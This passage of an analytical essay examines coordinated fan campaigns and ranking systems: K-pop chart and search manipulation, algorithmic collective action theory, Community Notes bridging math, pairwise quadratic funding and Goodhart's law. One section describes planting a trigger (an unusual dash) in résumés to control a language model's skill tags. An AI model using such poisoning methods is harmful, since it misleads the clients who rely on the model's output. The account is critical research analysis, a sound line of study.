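China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, went much further in August 2021, when it ordered platforms to remove all rankings of individual celebrities. Rankings of songs and films could stay, but platforms had to give less weight to likes and comments in them. The order did not distinguish between a fan with one account and a fan with 17. Xiao and colleagues were still observing campaigns in 2023, so the curbs did not end data work, but their study doesn't measure whether it declined.

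The study is better evidence of how fans organise than of how much they achieve. The organisers mostly judged success by their own impressions and sometimes adopted the researchers' suggestions. Two of the researchers had also taken part in fan campaigns for more than five years.

### Donations, books and buried accusations

In 2020 BTS gave $1 million to organisations supporting Black Lives Matter, the American movement against racism and police violence. Fans using the hashtag #MatchAMillion raised the same amount in 25 hours, according to the Lowy Institute's *K-pop “stans” unleashed*. One of the first fans to call for matching the donation told The Intercept that fans could move quickly because they were used to mobilising for new releases. Donations are harder to inflate than clicks, because opening more accounts doesn't give a person more money to donate.

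On TikTok, readers who thought the platform was failing to promote books by marginalised authors organised to interact more with those authors' content. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) gives this example and presents a mathematical model of such campaigns. The readers' likes reflected both what they enjoyed and a wish to change what other people saw. But they campaigned openly, for books they thought deserved readers.

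K-pop fans have used similar methods to hide unfavorable information. In 2020, Paper magazine reported that Twitter had begun to suggest "Taeyong bully" when people searched for Taeyong, a member of the group NCT 127, because of an incident when he was in middle school. A 19-year-old fan changed her Twitter name and picture to resemble those of a popular translator of Korean entertainment news. She then announced a made-up collaboration between Taeyong and the rapper Bad Bunny, with a link to an unrelated Korean article. The post had more than a thousand retweets within hours, and she said it cleared the search suggestions.

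Other fans did this without lying. A 16-year-old in London replied to tweets with positive phrases about Taeyong roughly twice a week. When people criticised Hongjoong, the leader of the group ATEEZ, for wearing cornrows, some of his fans flooded Twitter with phrases such as "Hongjoong best leader".

A test of openness would flag the fake translator but not the positive phrases, which fans posted publicly. Some fans also published guides to the technique. Someone who looked up Taeyong's name would probably not have seen the guides, but most people who read a chart don't see the fans' chat either.

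Judging campaigns by their aim works no better. The London fan sincerely believed that one comment Taeyong made as a young teenager shouldn't define him. That same year, K-pop fans flooded #WhiteLivesMatter with performance clips to stop white supremacists from using it, which was almost the same technique as burying an accusation. A platform that allowed one and punished the other would be deciding which causes deserve to win.

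The cases are easier to tell apart by their effect on other people. #MatchAMillion took nothing from anyone. The book campaign gave some authors more exposure and others less, but readers could still find whatever they wanted. Fans who cleared searches were trying to stop people from finding criticism. Black fans and other fans of colour told Paper that this silenced people hurt by the idols' behaviour.

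This test isn't perfect, since promoting one item on a list displaces another. A platform could still treat a campaign that promotes its own item differently from one that tries to hide someone else's message. It would then also have to act against the flooding of #WhiteLivesMatter, however good the cause. It would need a separate rule for open campaigns that promote a harmful message of their own, as Stop the Steal did.

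### How few people it takes

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general theory of how an organised minority can influence a system that learns from its users. In algorithmic collective action, a share α of users agree to change their data in a particular way. The platform trains its system on the mixture of changed and unchanged data, and the group succeeds if the trained system behaves as the group wants. The critical mass is the smallest share of users that achieves a given success rate.

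Suppose video makers want the system to treat any video with a certain hidden watermark as high quality. They add the watermark to their own videos and label them as high quality. If the platform learns perfectly from its data, the share they need for a success rate S is at most

$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta\,\xi}{1 - S + \Delta\,\xi}$$

Here ξ is the proportion of ordinary videos that already carry the watermark, and Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the ordinary data point to some other label for those videos. If one video in 1,000 carries the watermark and Δ is 1, a group needs no more than about 1% of users for a 90% success rate. If one in 10,000 carries it, about 0.1% is enough. A small group can determine what a rare signal means because little other data conflicts with the group's.

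Hardt and colleagues tested this with nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés and a language model that tagged each one with IT skills. The collective inserted an unusual dash after every twentieth word. When its members could also change the skill labels on their résumés, they reliably controlled the model's output by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 1%, 2% or 5% of the data, depending on the skill. Even then, they could get the skill onto the model's list but couldn't consistently make it the first choice.

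The paper calls this approach "decidedly not adversarial", because people are pursuing their own interests by sharing data and coordinating. That may be a fair description of the freelancers, but it leaves out their clients. Once the collective succeeded, the model would assign the skill to almost any résumé with the dash, whether or not the person had that skill. A client looking for a database administrator could then hire someone who wasn't qualified.

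Hardt and colleagues also considered why anyone would join. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to each person and the burden of taking part is c on the same scale. If the group achieves success S, a member gets S − c, while a free rider gets γS, where γ is the fraction of the benefit that reaches people who stay out. Joining is worthwhile once S exceeds c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.1 and free riders get 80% of the benefit, people will join only when S is above 0.5. A fan club can lower this threshold by reserving concert tickets for participants. A wealthy sponsor can instead pay people to join until the group sustains itself, and the theory applies whether that sponsor is a union or the agency in version B.

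*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) later extended the theory to groups that pool their data to estimate which strategy will work. One of its results implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) covers several groups acting on one platform, as rival fan clubs usually do.

### Sixty playlists

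Baumann and Mendler-Dünner applied the idea to music. They used about a million Spotify playlists to train Deezer's recommender, which recommends the next songs for a playlist based on the songs already in it. Members of the collective each added one new song to one of their existing playlists, and the researchers measured how often the system then recommended it to other people.

The song's position in the playlist made a great difference. In the method that worked best for small groups, each member placed it right after the least common song in the playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appear in only one playlist, so a single placement can dominate what the system learns about which songs follow a rare one. In a second method, which suited larger groups, members placed the new song just before a popular one, so that many of them reinforced the same connection.

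The study measures success by amplification, which is the share of other people's playlists for which the system recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the collective changed. An amplification of 1 means the group has influence in proportion to its size. Groups with as few as 60 playlists reached an amplification of up to 25. When the group controlled 0.02% of the data, or about 200 playlists, the average was 22.8, so the system recommended the song for about 46 playlists per 10,000. When the same number of people put the song in random positions, they achieved nothing.

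The side effects were small. Even when the collective had more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations replaced a song that the listener would have found relevant, and the losses were spread across artists of all levels of popularity. Members needed to know which songs were rare. Using stream counts that the researchers copied from Spotify's website in 2024, a group with 1% of the playlists still achieved more than 85% of the amplification possible with perfect information, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017.

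These results make it harder to defend such campaigns by comparing them to voting. People who pool their votes get influence in proportion to their numbers, which is an amplification of 1. One could argue for 1.8, which the system already gives common songs. But an amplification of 25 comes from clever placement, and the group has no better claim to it than a label that hires a good statistician. One person without any fans could also make 60 playlists in an afternoon. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that individuals with many playlists could misuse the method, and that popular artists could copy it and increase the inequality it was meant to reduce.

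### When over-rating a niche item helps

Fedorova and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that a campaign can correct a recommender's mistake. In their model, most users like popular items and a minority like niche ones. The platform can't show every item to everyone, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of ratings and fills in the rest from those. If the minority's pattern is too weak to keep, the system predicts that its members like nothing in particular and recommends popular items.

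A music site might have 4,000 mainstream listeners and four hits, each with 1,000 fans who rate it 1 and everything else 0. Another 100 people like only one niche song, which they rate 1. The strength of each rating pattern is its squared singular value, which measures how much of the ratings table it accounts for. Here that equals the number of fans, so each hit has a strength of 1,000 and the niche song has 100. If the system discards patterns with a strength of 225 or less, it gives the 100 niche listeners a hit they don't want.

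Now suppose that m mainstream listeners agree to give the niche song a rating of η, although they don't care for it. The model guarantees that this will work if

$$0<\eta<\kappa \quad\text{and}\quad L^2 < \min\{\sigma^2,\; \eta^2 m + b\} - \eta\sqrt{n}\,A$$

L² is the strength a pattern must exceed for the system to keep it (225), σ² is the strength of the weakest mainstream pattern (1,000), b is the niche song's original strength (100), and n is the number of popular songs (4). A is the highest total rating the campaigners give to any one hit. Every mainstream listener rates their favourite at least κ, which is 1 here.

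If 100 fans of each hit take part, m is 400 and A is 100. With a rating of 0.9, the right-hand side is 424 − 180 = 244, which is above 225. The system keeps the niche song's pattern and recommends the song to the 100 people who want it. The campaigners still get their favourite hits, because 0.9 is less than 1. If they rate the niche song 0.5, its pattern is still too weak and the 100 listeners get a hit again. If they rate it 1.1, the system starts recommending it to the campaigners.

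When both conditions hold, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. Part of the reason is that minority users with other tastes get nothing they like either before or after the campaign. The model also leaves out the campaigners' time and the artists whose songs lose recommendations. The platform benefits too, even though the users may see their campaign as a protest against it, because its recommendations become more accurate and its total engagement rises by η for each campaigner.

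Fedorova and colleagues assume that the campaigners care at least slightly about the minority and know a good deal about the system. To calculate a suitable rating, the campaigners need several estimates, including the platform's cut-off and the strength of mainstream tastes. Fedorova and colleagues prove that the method tolerates some error in these estimates. But the organisers whom Xiao and colleagues studied had to work out basic rules by trial and error, and would have struggled to estimate a singular value. In the simplest version of their model, Fedorova and colleagues also assume that the two groups have no tastes in common, although they relax this in an appendix.

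### The Goodreads test and the survey

Fedorova and colleagues tested whether a less carefully planned campaign could work. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, using the records of 85,238 users of Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. The model had to pick two books out of four for each user. It was at least partly right for 98.8% of test users, but mostly because it recommended popular books to people who liked them.

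The researchers then simulated a campaign for ten little-known target authors. They took 80% of the users who were interested in the 30 most popular books and gave each of them one new book by a target author, plus one, three or seven extra interactions with the target authors' older books. They tested the model on readers who really had listed one of the target books, with popular authors' books as the alternatives. Without the campaign, the model recommended the target book in 47 of 149 cases. With the smallest campaign, it did so in 145. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.2%.

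The improvement is impressive, but it came from a large campaign. Fan organisers estimate that even a big event attracts at most a fifth of a club's followers, who are already keen. Fedorova and colleagues expect that smaller groups would also succeed, but they didn't test this because of the cost of training. The overall accuracy figure may also understate the harm. The alternatives in that test were random books, so the model probably seldom had the chance to recommend a target book to someone who didn't want it.

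The researchers also surveyed 100 American internet users in May 2025. Twenty had deliberately interacted with something so that the platform would show it to other people, and 20 had avoided interacting with something so that others would see less of it. Thirty-two had done at least one of these. Of the 20 who had boosted something, 16 mentioned promoting a creator or source that they liked or supported. Those who held back mostly wanted to limit harmful or political content. The sample is small and the survey asked about individual behaviour, so it doesn't show that a third of users join organised campaigns, but it does suggest that many likes don't simply record what someone enjoyed.

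### The same strategy with a selfish motive

If an agency paid the same 400 listeners to give the niche song a 0.9, the 100 niche listeners would benefit just as much, because they want a song that the system wasn't recommending to them. If the system already recommended the song to everyone who wanted it, the same campaign couldn't improve any listener's recommendations, whether kind people or an agency organised it.

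A selfish group also has less reason to respect the upper limit on the rating. Volunteers who over-rate a song get worse recommendations themselves, which gives them a reason to stop. People paid to take part may not care what the platform recommends to their accounts. The limit matters more on a platform that shows each person a list of songs instead of one, because the rating must then stay below that of the lowest-placed song each mainstream listener would otherwise get.

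The operator can't tell from its existing data whether a neglected audience exists, because the lack of data about that audience caused the problem. It could find out by showing the song to a few hundred people outside the campaign and seeing how they respond. This test would help the niche listeners even if nobody had campaigned for them.

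## The view that agreement across groups should count most

Testing a song on a few hundred people outside a campaign gives an operator evidence that the campaigners' clicks don't provide. Bridging-based ranking extends this idea to every item. It favours items approved by people who usually disagree, and gives less weight to extra support from people who usually agree. The operator doesn't need to know why anyone clicked or who organised them.

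This approach is practical because it doesn't require knowing voters' motives. An operator can use the past votes in the platform's log to measure who usually agrees with whom, without needing contracts or private messages that the log doesn't contain. The approach also makes sense statistically, because votes from like-minded people are correlated and each extra one adds very little information. A like from someone who has skipped everything else by a band is harder to predict than a fan's, and so more informative.

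An agency would also get less for its money, since recruiting another 10,000 listeners with the same taste would barely change the song's rank. The operator's mistakes would do less damage too. An honest group wrongly flagged for manipulation can lose its account, as No Kings briefly did. Under a bridging rule, the group keeps its account but loses some rank, and nobody has to accuse it of anything. However, honest fans lose influence, and minorities with distinctive tastes may lose the most.

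### Ovadya and Thorburn's proposal

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) state the idea most fully in *Bridging Systems*, though they were mainly worried about political division, not bought votes. They call feeds, search engines and even human facilitators "attention allocators" because each selects the few things people will see from a great many. In their view, allocators that reward whatever attracts attention have a "bias toward division", since inflammatory material attracts a lot of it. They want allocators to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides" instead, making room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation.

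To pursue that goal, a system needs a model of who is divided from whom, which Ovadya and Thorburn call a relation model. It might be a network of who follows whom, or a map that places people who vote alike close together. The operator then needs a signal, a number that estimates how much showing a particular item would help. The operator also needs separate metrics to check whether relations between the groups are improving, because the signal can rise while those relations stay the same.

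Their most promising signal is "diverse approval", which is high when people who would normally disagree both respond well to an item. If 90% of users like a post and the other 10% all belong to one group that hates it, the post has large majority approval but little diverse approval. Diverse approval doesn't require people to agree about the facts, since someone can appreciate a fair statement of a view they reject. Ranking by it also differs from showing people more from the other side, which some research suggests can make relations worse.

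Versions of this idea were in use before it had a name. YourView, a non-profit site that ran before Australia's 2013 federal election, gave each participant a credibility score based mainly on how much support their comments attracted from people who disagreed with them on the issue. Support from credible opponents counted for more, much as Google's PageRank algorithm gave more weight to links from well-linked pages. Polis, a consultation tool used in Taiwan, sorts participants into two to five groups by their votes and highlights the comments that all the groups support. Facebook experimented with "diverse positive motifs" to find good conversations, according to documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from the company.

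Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge weaknesses in this approach, including limited evidence for the validity of diverse approval. An operator who maximised it might fill the feed with cat videos, which nearly everyone likes but which do nothing to improve political understanding. People on the left and right may also share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that appeals to it would score well. Some critics think certain divides shouldn't be bridged at all, or that destructive conflict sometimes drives necessary social change.

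For a music chart, the harder problem is choosing which groups' agreement should count. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how a system should tell a deep political split from a harmless difference, such as that between librarians and people who like fishing. Democrats and Republicans might both enjoy a song, but their political divide may have nothing to do with music, and the song's admirers could still all belong to one fan club.

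### Scoring an item by its least approving group

If an operator already knows which groups matter, it can rank each item by its lowest approval rate in any of them. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, write this as

$$a_{\min}(s,\mathcal G)=\min\{a(s,G)\;:\;G\in\mathcal G\}$$

Here s is the item, 𝒢 is the set of groups, G is any one of them, and a(s, G) is the proportion of people in G who approve of s. The item's score is the smallest of those proportions.

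Suppose group G₁ has 9,000 people and group G₂ has 1,000. Song X has the approval of 95% of G₁ and 30% of G₂, while song Y has 60% and 55%. X wins on total votes, 8,850 to 5,950. Y wins if each song is scored by its lowest approval in either group, 55% to 30%. If another 10,000 people join G₁ and all of them approve of X, its lowest approval is still 30%.

This independence from group size was useful to Konya and colleagues, who worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. They expected unequal turnout and didn't want to exclude people to balance the numbers. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues, then a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on some of one another's, and software estimated the votes they hadn't cast. A language model condensed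 the statements with the broadest support into clearer ones, which people reviewed before a final vote. The process produced five statements to world leaders and five to residents of the region, each with at least 84% agreement on every side.

Those figures are striking for a time of war, but the participants had all chosen to work for peace, so the same statements might have done much worse with the wider public. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study and had little opportunity to run controlled tests.

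The team also found that one small group's disapproval could give a good statement a low score under the formula. The more groups an operator defines, by age, sex, religion and so on, the more likely it is that a small one will have a low approval rate, perhaps only because the software guessed its votes badly. The team therefore also accepted statements that scored well under the method X uses for its Community Notes.

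A chart also lacks the denominator that an approval rate needs. The log of the song campaign contains 10,000 likes and no dislikes, so every group in it has an approval rate of 100%. To use the formula, the operator would have to record who heard the song without liking it.

### The Community Notes model

Community Notes lets X users attach short explanations to posts they think are misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch and at first published notes by supermajority, when at least 84% of ratings were "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts the score that user u will give to note n:

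$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

Here μ is how favourably people rate notes in general, and i_u is how much more generous user u is than average. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale that the system works out from past ratings. The model predicts a better rating when the two factors have the same sign, because their product is then positive, and a worse one when their signs differ. The note intercept, i_n, is the part of a note's support that its raters' generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain.

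Nobody tells the system who is left-wing or right-wing. It starts with a table of who rated what and looks for the values that best reproduce it, by making this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{ratings}}\Big[(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\,(\mu^2+i_u^2+i_n^2)+0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)\Big]$$

The squared difference between the actual rating r_un and the predicted one measures how badly the model fits. The other terms penalize large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoint factors, so the system attributes as much support as it can to viewpoint before it raises a note's intercept. X shows a note publicly if its intercept reaches 0.40.

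In 2022 the system ran this calculation twice. After the first run it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, and people who had written too many poor notes. This removed roughly half the raters and half the ratings.

### How unanimous support can fail

Suppose every rater of a note has μ + i_u = 0.4 and chooses "helpful". For the model to predict their ratings perfectly, the note's intercept and the viewpoint term must add up to 0.6 for each rater. This example keeps the users' values fixed for simplicity, but the real system adjusts them too.

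If all the raters have a viewpoint of 0.5, the system minimises

$$(0.6-i_n-0.5f_n)^2+0.15\,i_n^2+0.03\,f_n^2$$

At the minimum, the leftover error e satisfies e = 0.15i_n and 0.5e = 0.03f_n, so f_n = 2.5i_n. Substituting this into e = 0.6 − i_n − 0.5f_n gives 0.15i_n = 0.6 − 2.25i_n, so i_n = 0.25. The note fails, even though everyone who rated it found it helpful.

If half the raters are at 0.5 and half at −0.5, a non-zero f_n would improve the predictions for one half and worsen them for the other, so the best value is 0. The intercept alone then has to account for the ratings. It comes to 0.6/1.15, or about 0.52, which is high enough for the note to pass.

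| Who rates the note, and how | Note intercept | Shown publicly? |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5, all "helpful" | 0.25 | No |
| 95% at 0.5 and 5% at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0.39 | No |
| 94% at 0.5 and 6% at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0.40 | Yes, just |
| Half at each, all "helpful" | 0.52 | Yes |
| Half at each, those at 0.5 "helpful", those at −0.5 "not helpful" | 0.09 | No |

The step from 5% to 6% shows how much difference a few unexpected supporters can make. With the values fitted to the one-sided crowd, the model predicts a rating of only 0.34 from someone at −0.5. If that person gives a 1, the squared error is about 300 times that for a rater at 0.5. A handful of such errors is enough to pull the note's viewpoint factor down and its intercept up. So the two sides don't need equal numbers of raters, but those who rate the note from the opposing side must generally approve of it. In an evenly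 split crowd where everyone at 0.5 approves, 72% of those at −0.5 must also approve.

Adding more raters in the same proportions changes none of these results as long as the penalties apply to every rating, because the errors and the penalties then grow together. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), four of whose authors work on Community Notes, gives the formula with the penalties inside the sum over ratings. So 10,000 raters at 0.5 would raise a note's intercept no more than ten would. If each note's penalty applied only once, the one-sided note would still fall short. Its intercept would rise slowly with the number of raters but never pass 0.27, while the evenly supported note's would approach 0.60.

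If the 10,000 people in the song campaign rate the song this way, it gets the same intercept in Versions A and B, because both contain the same accounts with the same histories. The intercept is 0.25 if the accounts all sit at 0.5, and 0.52 if they divide evenly. Supporters of bridging can accept this, because they are trying to measure breadth of support. But in practice the two crowds might differ. Fans often resemble each other, whereas an agency that hires strangers may get a varied crowd without trying, in which case its song would score higher than the fans' song. Coordinated raters could also build opposed voting histories on purpose.

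### Community Notes in use

Before adopting the method, Twitter tested it on its own users in a December 2021 survey. Wojcik and colleagues showed some people potentially misleading posts alone and others the same posts with notes. People who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by supermajority, the figure was 22%. Respondents also found the model's notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

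The researchers had used that survey to choose among several methods, so part of the winner's lead may have been luck. In a new survey in April 2022, with different notes, the model's notes still clearly reduced agreement, by 26%, but the new survey included no supermajority notes for comparison.

The deployed system has since grown more complicated. According to the documentation of Community Notes (2025), X runs several versions of the model on different slices of the ratings, such as those from particular regions or on particular topics. It also has a rule that marks a note as not helpful when raters with positive viewpoints and raters with negative viewpoints both dislike it. The rule applies if at least three raters on each side have rated the note, the average rating on each side is 0.4 or less, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less.

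In X's data from January 2025, Selvam and colleagues found that 88.1% of 1.85 million notes needed more ratings, while 7.9% had "helpful" status and 4.0% "not helpful". A fact-checking system can leave most notes unpublished, since a bad note may do more harm than a missing one, but a chart has to give every song a position.

The raters aren't a representative sample either. Most of the ratings in Twitter's early data came from people who happened to see the post while using the site, so an author's followers were more likely than others to rate notes on that author's posts. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a feed where contributors can rate unpublished notes, which prioritizes recent notes on fast-spreading posts. This may bring in a wider range of raters, but they still choose which notes to rate.

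X has kept the model to a single viewpoint dimension. In 2022, adding a second one reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. A single dimension suits notes on American politics, where it captures much of the disagreement, but it wouldn't suit a music site, where fans of the same singer may be spread across the whole political scale and look like a diverse crowd.

### Discounting each pair of supporters

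An operator can avoid choosing a scale by looking at pairs of people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a rule of this kind for sharing out money among projects that benefit many people. It modifies quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl designed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* to steer a sponsor's money towards projects with many small donors.

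Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If 100 listeners each give $1 to record a song, the sum of the square roots is 100, so the song receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one listener gives $100, the song receives $100 and the sponsor pays nothing. In effect, the sponsor pays 2√(c_i c_j) for every pair of donors i and j, where c_i and c_j are their contributions. The 100 listeners form 4,950 pairs, and the sponsor pays $2 for each.

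Two dishonest donors can exploit this. If they each put $1,000 into a fake project and later split the proceeds, the sponsor adds $2,000, and there is no limit to what they can extract by putting in more. Buterin, in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, therefore multiplies each pair's subsidy by a discount:

$$k_{ij}=\frac{M}{M+T_{ij}},\qquad T_{ij}=\sum_p\sqrt{c_{i\to p}\,c_{j\to p}}$$

T_ij measures how much money i and j have given to the same projects, by adding up the square root of the product of their contributions to each project p. The sponsor chooses the amount M. A pair that has supported nothing in common before starts with little discount, and the discount increases as their shared giving grows.

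With M set at $10, the two dishonest donors have T = 1,000 and a discount factor of about 0.0099, so they get $19.80 instead of $2,000. They can't get more than $20, however much they put in.

If the 100 listeners have only this song in common, T is 1 for each pair and the sponsor adds $9,000. If they are fans who each gave $1 to the same 100 songs in that funding round, T is 100 for each pair and the sponsor adds only $900 to each song. The sponsor therefore adds ten times as much to a song that unites people who otherwise support different songs as to one of many backed by the same crowd.

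The protection is much weaker against a large crowd than against a few rich accomplices. A group of n people who coordinate fully can extract up to n(n − 1)M, which is $900 for ten people but about $1 billion for 10,000. The sponsor can lower M to stay within budget, but then honest donors get less too. As with the notes model, the fans and the paid listeners in the song campaign would have identical records, so they would get the same treatment.

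Buterin regards that as unavoidable. The overlap in giving might come from someone running fake accounts or from two relatives who care about each other, and the formula limits the sponsor's loss in either case. Replying to a critic, he wrote that it seems "fundamentally impossible" to distinguish a project that benefits N people from one that has tricked N people into thinking so. Good and bad organisers both work by getting people to support the same thing. The critic had suggested that two conspirators could avoid the discount by running separate campaigns to persuade strangers to fund fake projects, and never giving to the same project themselves. Buterin agreed that this was a risk and suggested partly refunding donors years later, depending on how many people by then thought the project had been a good idea.

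Another reader objected that people who care deeply about climate change would fund the same projects and lose their subsidies even if they hadn't colluded. Buterin conceded that the rule discriminates against strong, sincere preferences more than ordinary quadratic funding does. But he argued that close-knit groups need the sponsor less, because they can already raise money through social pressure or, if they are nations or towns, through taxes. This is a good argument about subsidies but a less persuasive one about charts, because a fan club's ability to organise is no reason to count fewer of its members as listeners.

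A participant in the same discussion proposed applying the idea to votes, so that two people whose past votes were highly correlated would have less influence on the next poll. The Hugo Awards for science fiction already use a nomination rule with a similar aim. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) developed a "connection-oriented" version of quadratic funding for a real crowdfunding platform. They argue that the original version went wrong there because it treated donors as isolated and selfish, when many had ties to each other.

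### Trials in feeds and comment threads

Ordering a whole feed is a much broader task than choosing a note to put under a post. The largest independent test of bridging in feeds is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. The researchers recruited people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and gave them a browser extension that could rearrange what they saw. The 9,386 participants either kept the platform's own ranking or got one of five alternatives.

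The Diverse Approval alternative came closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's proposal. It replaced posts about political and social issues with others that an average Republican and an average Democrat would both find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each candidate post from 1 to 5 for each party. A post needed at least 3 for both, and its overall score was the lower of the two. This is the lowest-group rule with predicted opinions in place of votes. The researchers didn't systematically check those predictions against real people's opinions. Crowds also couldn't vote posts up, so the trial didn't test how such a feed would handle organised fans.

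Two other alternatives reordered the posts and comments that people would have seen anyway. Uprank Bridging used automatic classifiers to move up writing that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A variant also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage. Both moved items by an average of about 30% of the length of the list. These rankings promoted a style of writing that the researchers expected to bridge divides, whether or not opposing groups approved of it. The two remaining alternatives added news from varied sources or inserted posts that challenged political stereotypes.

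With all five combined, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other, on a scale of 0 to 100, shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of roughly 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues had reported a 2.1-point reduction after ten days of moving hostile partisan posts down people's feeds on X.

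The evidence for bridging on its own is weaker. Hostility was lower with both Diverse Approval and Uprank Bridging, but neither effect was statistically significant. The variant that also moved hostile posts down had a significant effect of 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news had a significant effect of 0.044. The two reordering methods didn't differ significantly from each other, so the trial doesn't establish that demoting hostile posts made the difference. Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey, although those who left didn't differ noticeably from those who stayed.

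The effects might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone. The extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, and writers had no reason to adapt to a ranking that only a few thousand people used. Under a platform-wide ranking, journalists and politicians might start writing for both sides, or might learn to produce bland posts that offend nobody.

Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings needn't conflict with a platform's interest in keeping people on the site. Across the five alternatives, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Diverse Approval fits that conclusion less well than the others because it was the only one that reduced time spent on X. It had no significant effect on time spent on Facebook or Reddit.

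## The view that the ranking target is what needs fixing

Bridging changes whose approval counts, but it still treats a like as a sign of what other people would value. A fan in the song campaign presses the like button because she wants strangers to see the song. Her click is therefore poor evidence that they would enjoy it, even though she hasn't lied or broken a rule.

Critics of the ranking objective argue that coordination does damage because operators reward a poor proxy for value. If a ranking measured how much a new listener would value a song, 10,000 clicks from people who already love it would carry little weight, and it would hardly matter who had organised them. Operators could then spend less effort looking for campaigns.

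Ordinary users also click with the algorithm in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a music experiment in which researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. Participants changed their behaviour according to how they thought the system learned. Nearly half also reported doing this on the platforms they normally use, for instance by keeping separate accounts for different moods. They were mostly steering their own recommendations, but an operator who assumes their clicks simply reflect what they like will misread them too.

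The argument also applies to tactics that need no organised clicking. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American Pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the operators' main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement. Facebook could remove the administrators, but others could use the same tactic as long as the feed rewarded it.

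### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people use it to control the economy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark, known as Goodhart's law. The more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it in 1997.

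Manheim and Garrabrant later split the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Likes may match value only roughly, so the most-liked songs are partly lucky ("regressional"). The match may hold for ordinary songs but fail for extreme ones ("extremal"). Likes may correlate with value without causing it, so adding likes doesn't make a song better ("causal"). Finally, someone may game the count ("adversarial").

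For a ranking operator, it matters most whether the proxy was always loose or loosened once people aimed at it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model that helps to separate these failures:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Let M = G + ξ, where M is an item's measured score, G is its true worth and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A song that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be worth only 2 points more than average. The scores exaggerate differences in worth, but an operator can tolerate this because sorting by score still puts the songs in the best order that the scores allow.

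The result is worse if very large discrepancies are more common than very large differences in worth. When both follow power laws and the discrepancy has the heavier tail, then among the top items, higher scores go with lower worth. Campaigns can produce such discrepancies, because a few songs get an enormous push and most get none.

Suppose that likes track quality perfectly on a chart of 1,000 songs until agencies have a reason to buy them. Each song has between 1,000 and 5,000 likes. Agencies then pick ten songs at random and buy 10,000 likes for each. Those ten songs take the top ten places, although on average they are no better than the rest of the chart.

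Better data can make a proxy more accurate, but campaigners can then target the improved proxy. What a proxy measures can also change without anyone gaming it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that watching a video presumably became a weaker sign of interest after Twitter began to play videos automatically.

### Engagement as a measurement

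Their paper treats value the way psychologists treat depression or intelligence, as something hidden that researchers infer from behaviour. The designer first has to say what counts as value, partly by choosing an "anchor", an action whose meaning is fairly certain. For Twitter's notifications, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

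A simplified version shows how the anchor gives meaning to other actions. Let V be 1 if a user values a notification and 0 if not, let A be 1 if the user presses "See less often", and let b be some other action, such as replying. If dissatisfied users are equally likely to press the button whatever else they did, then

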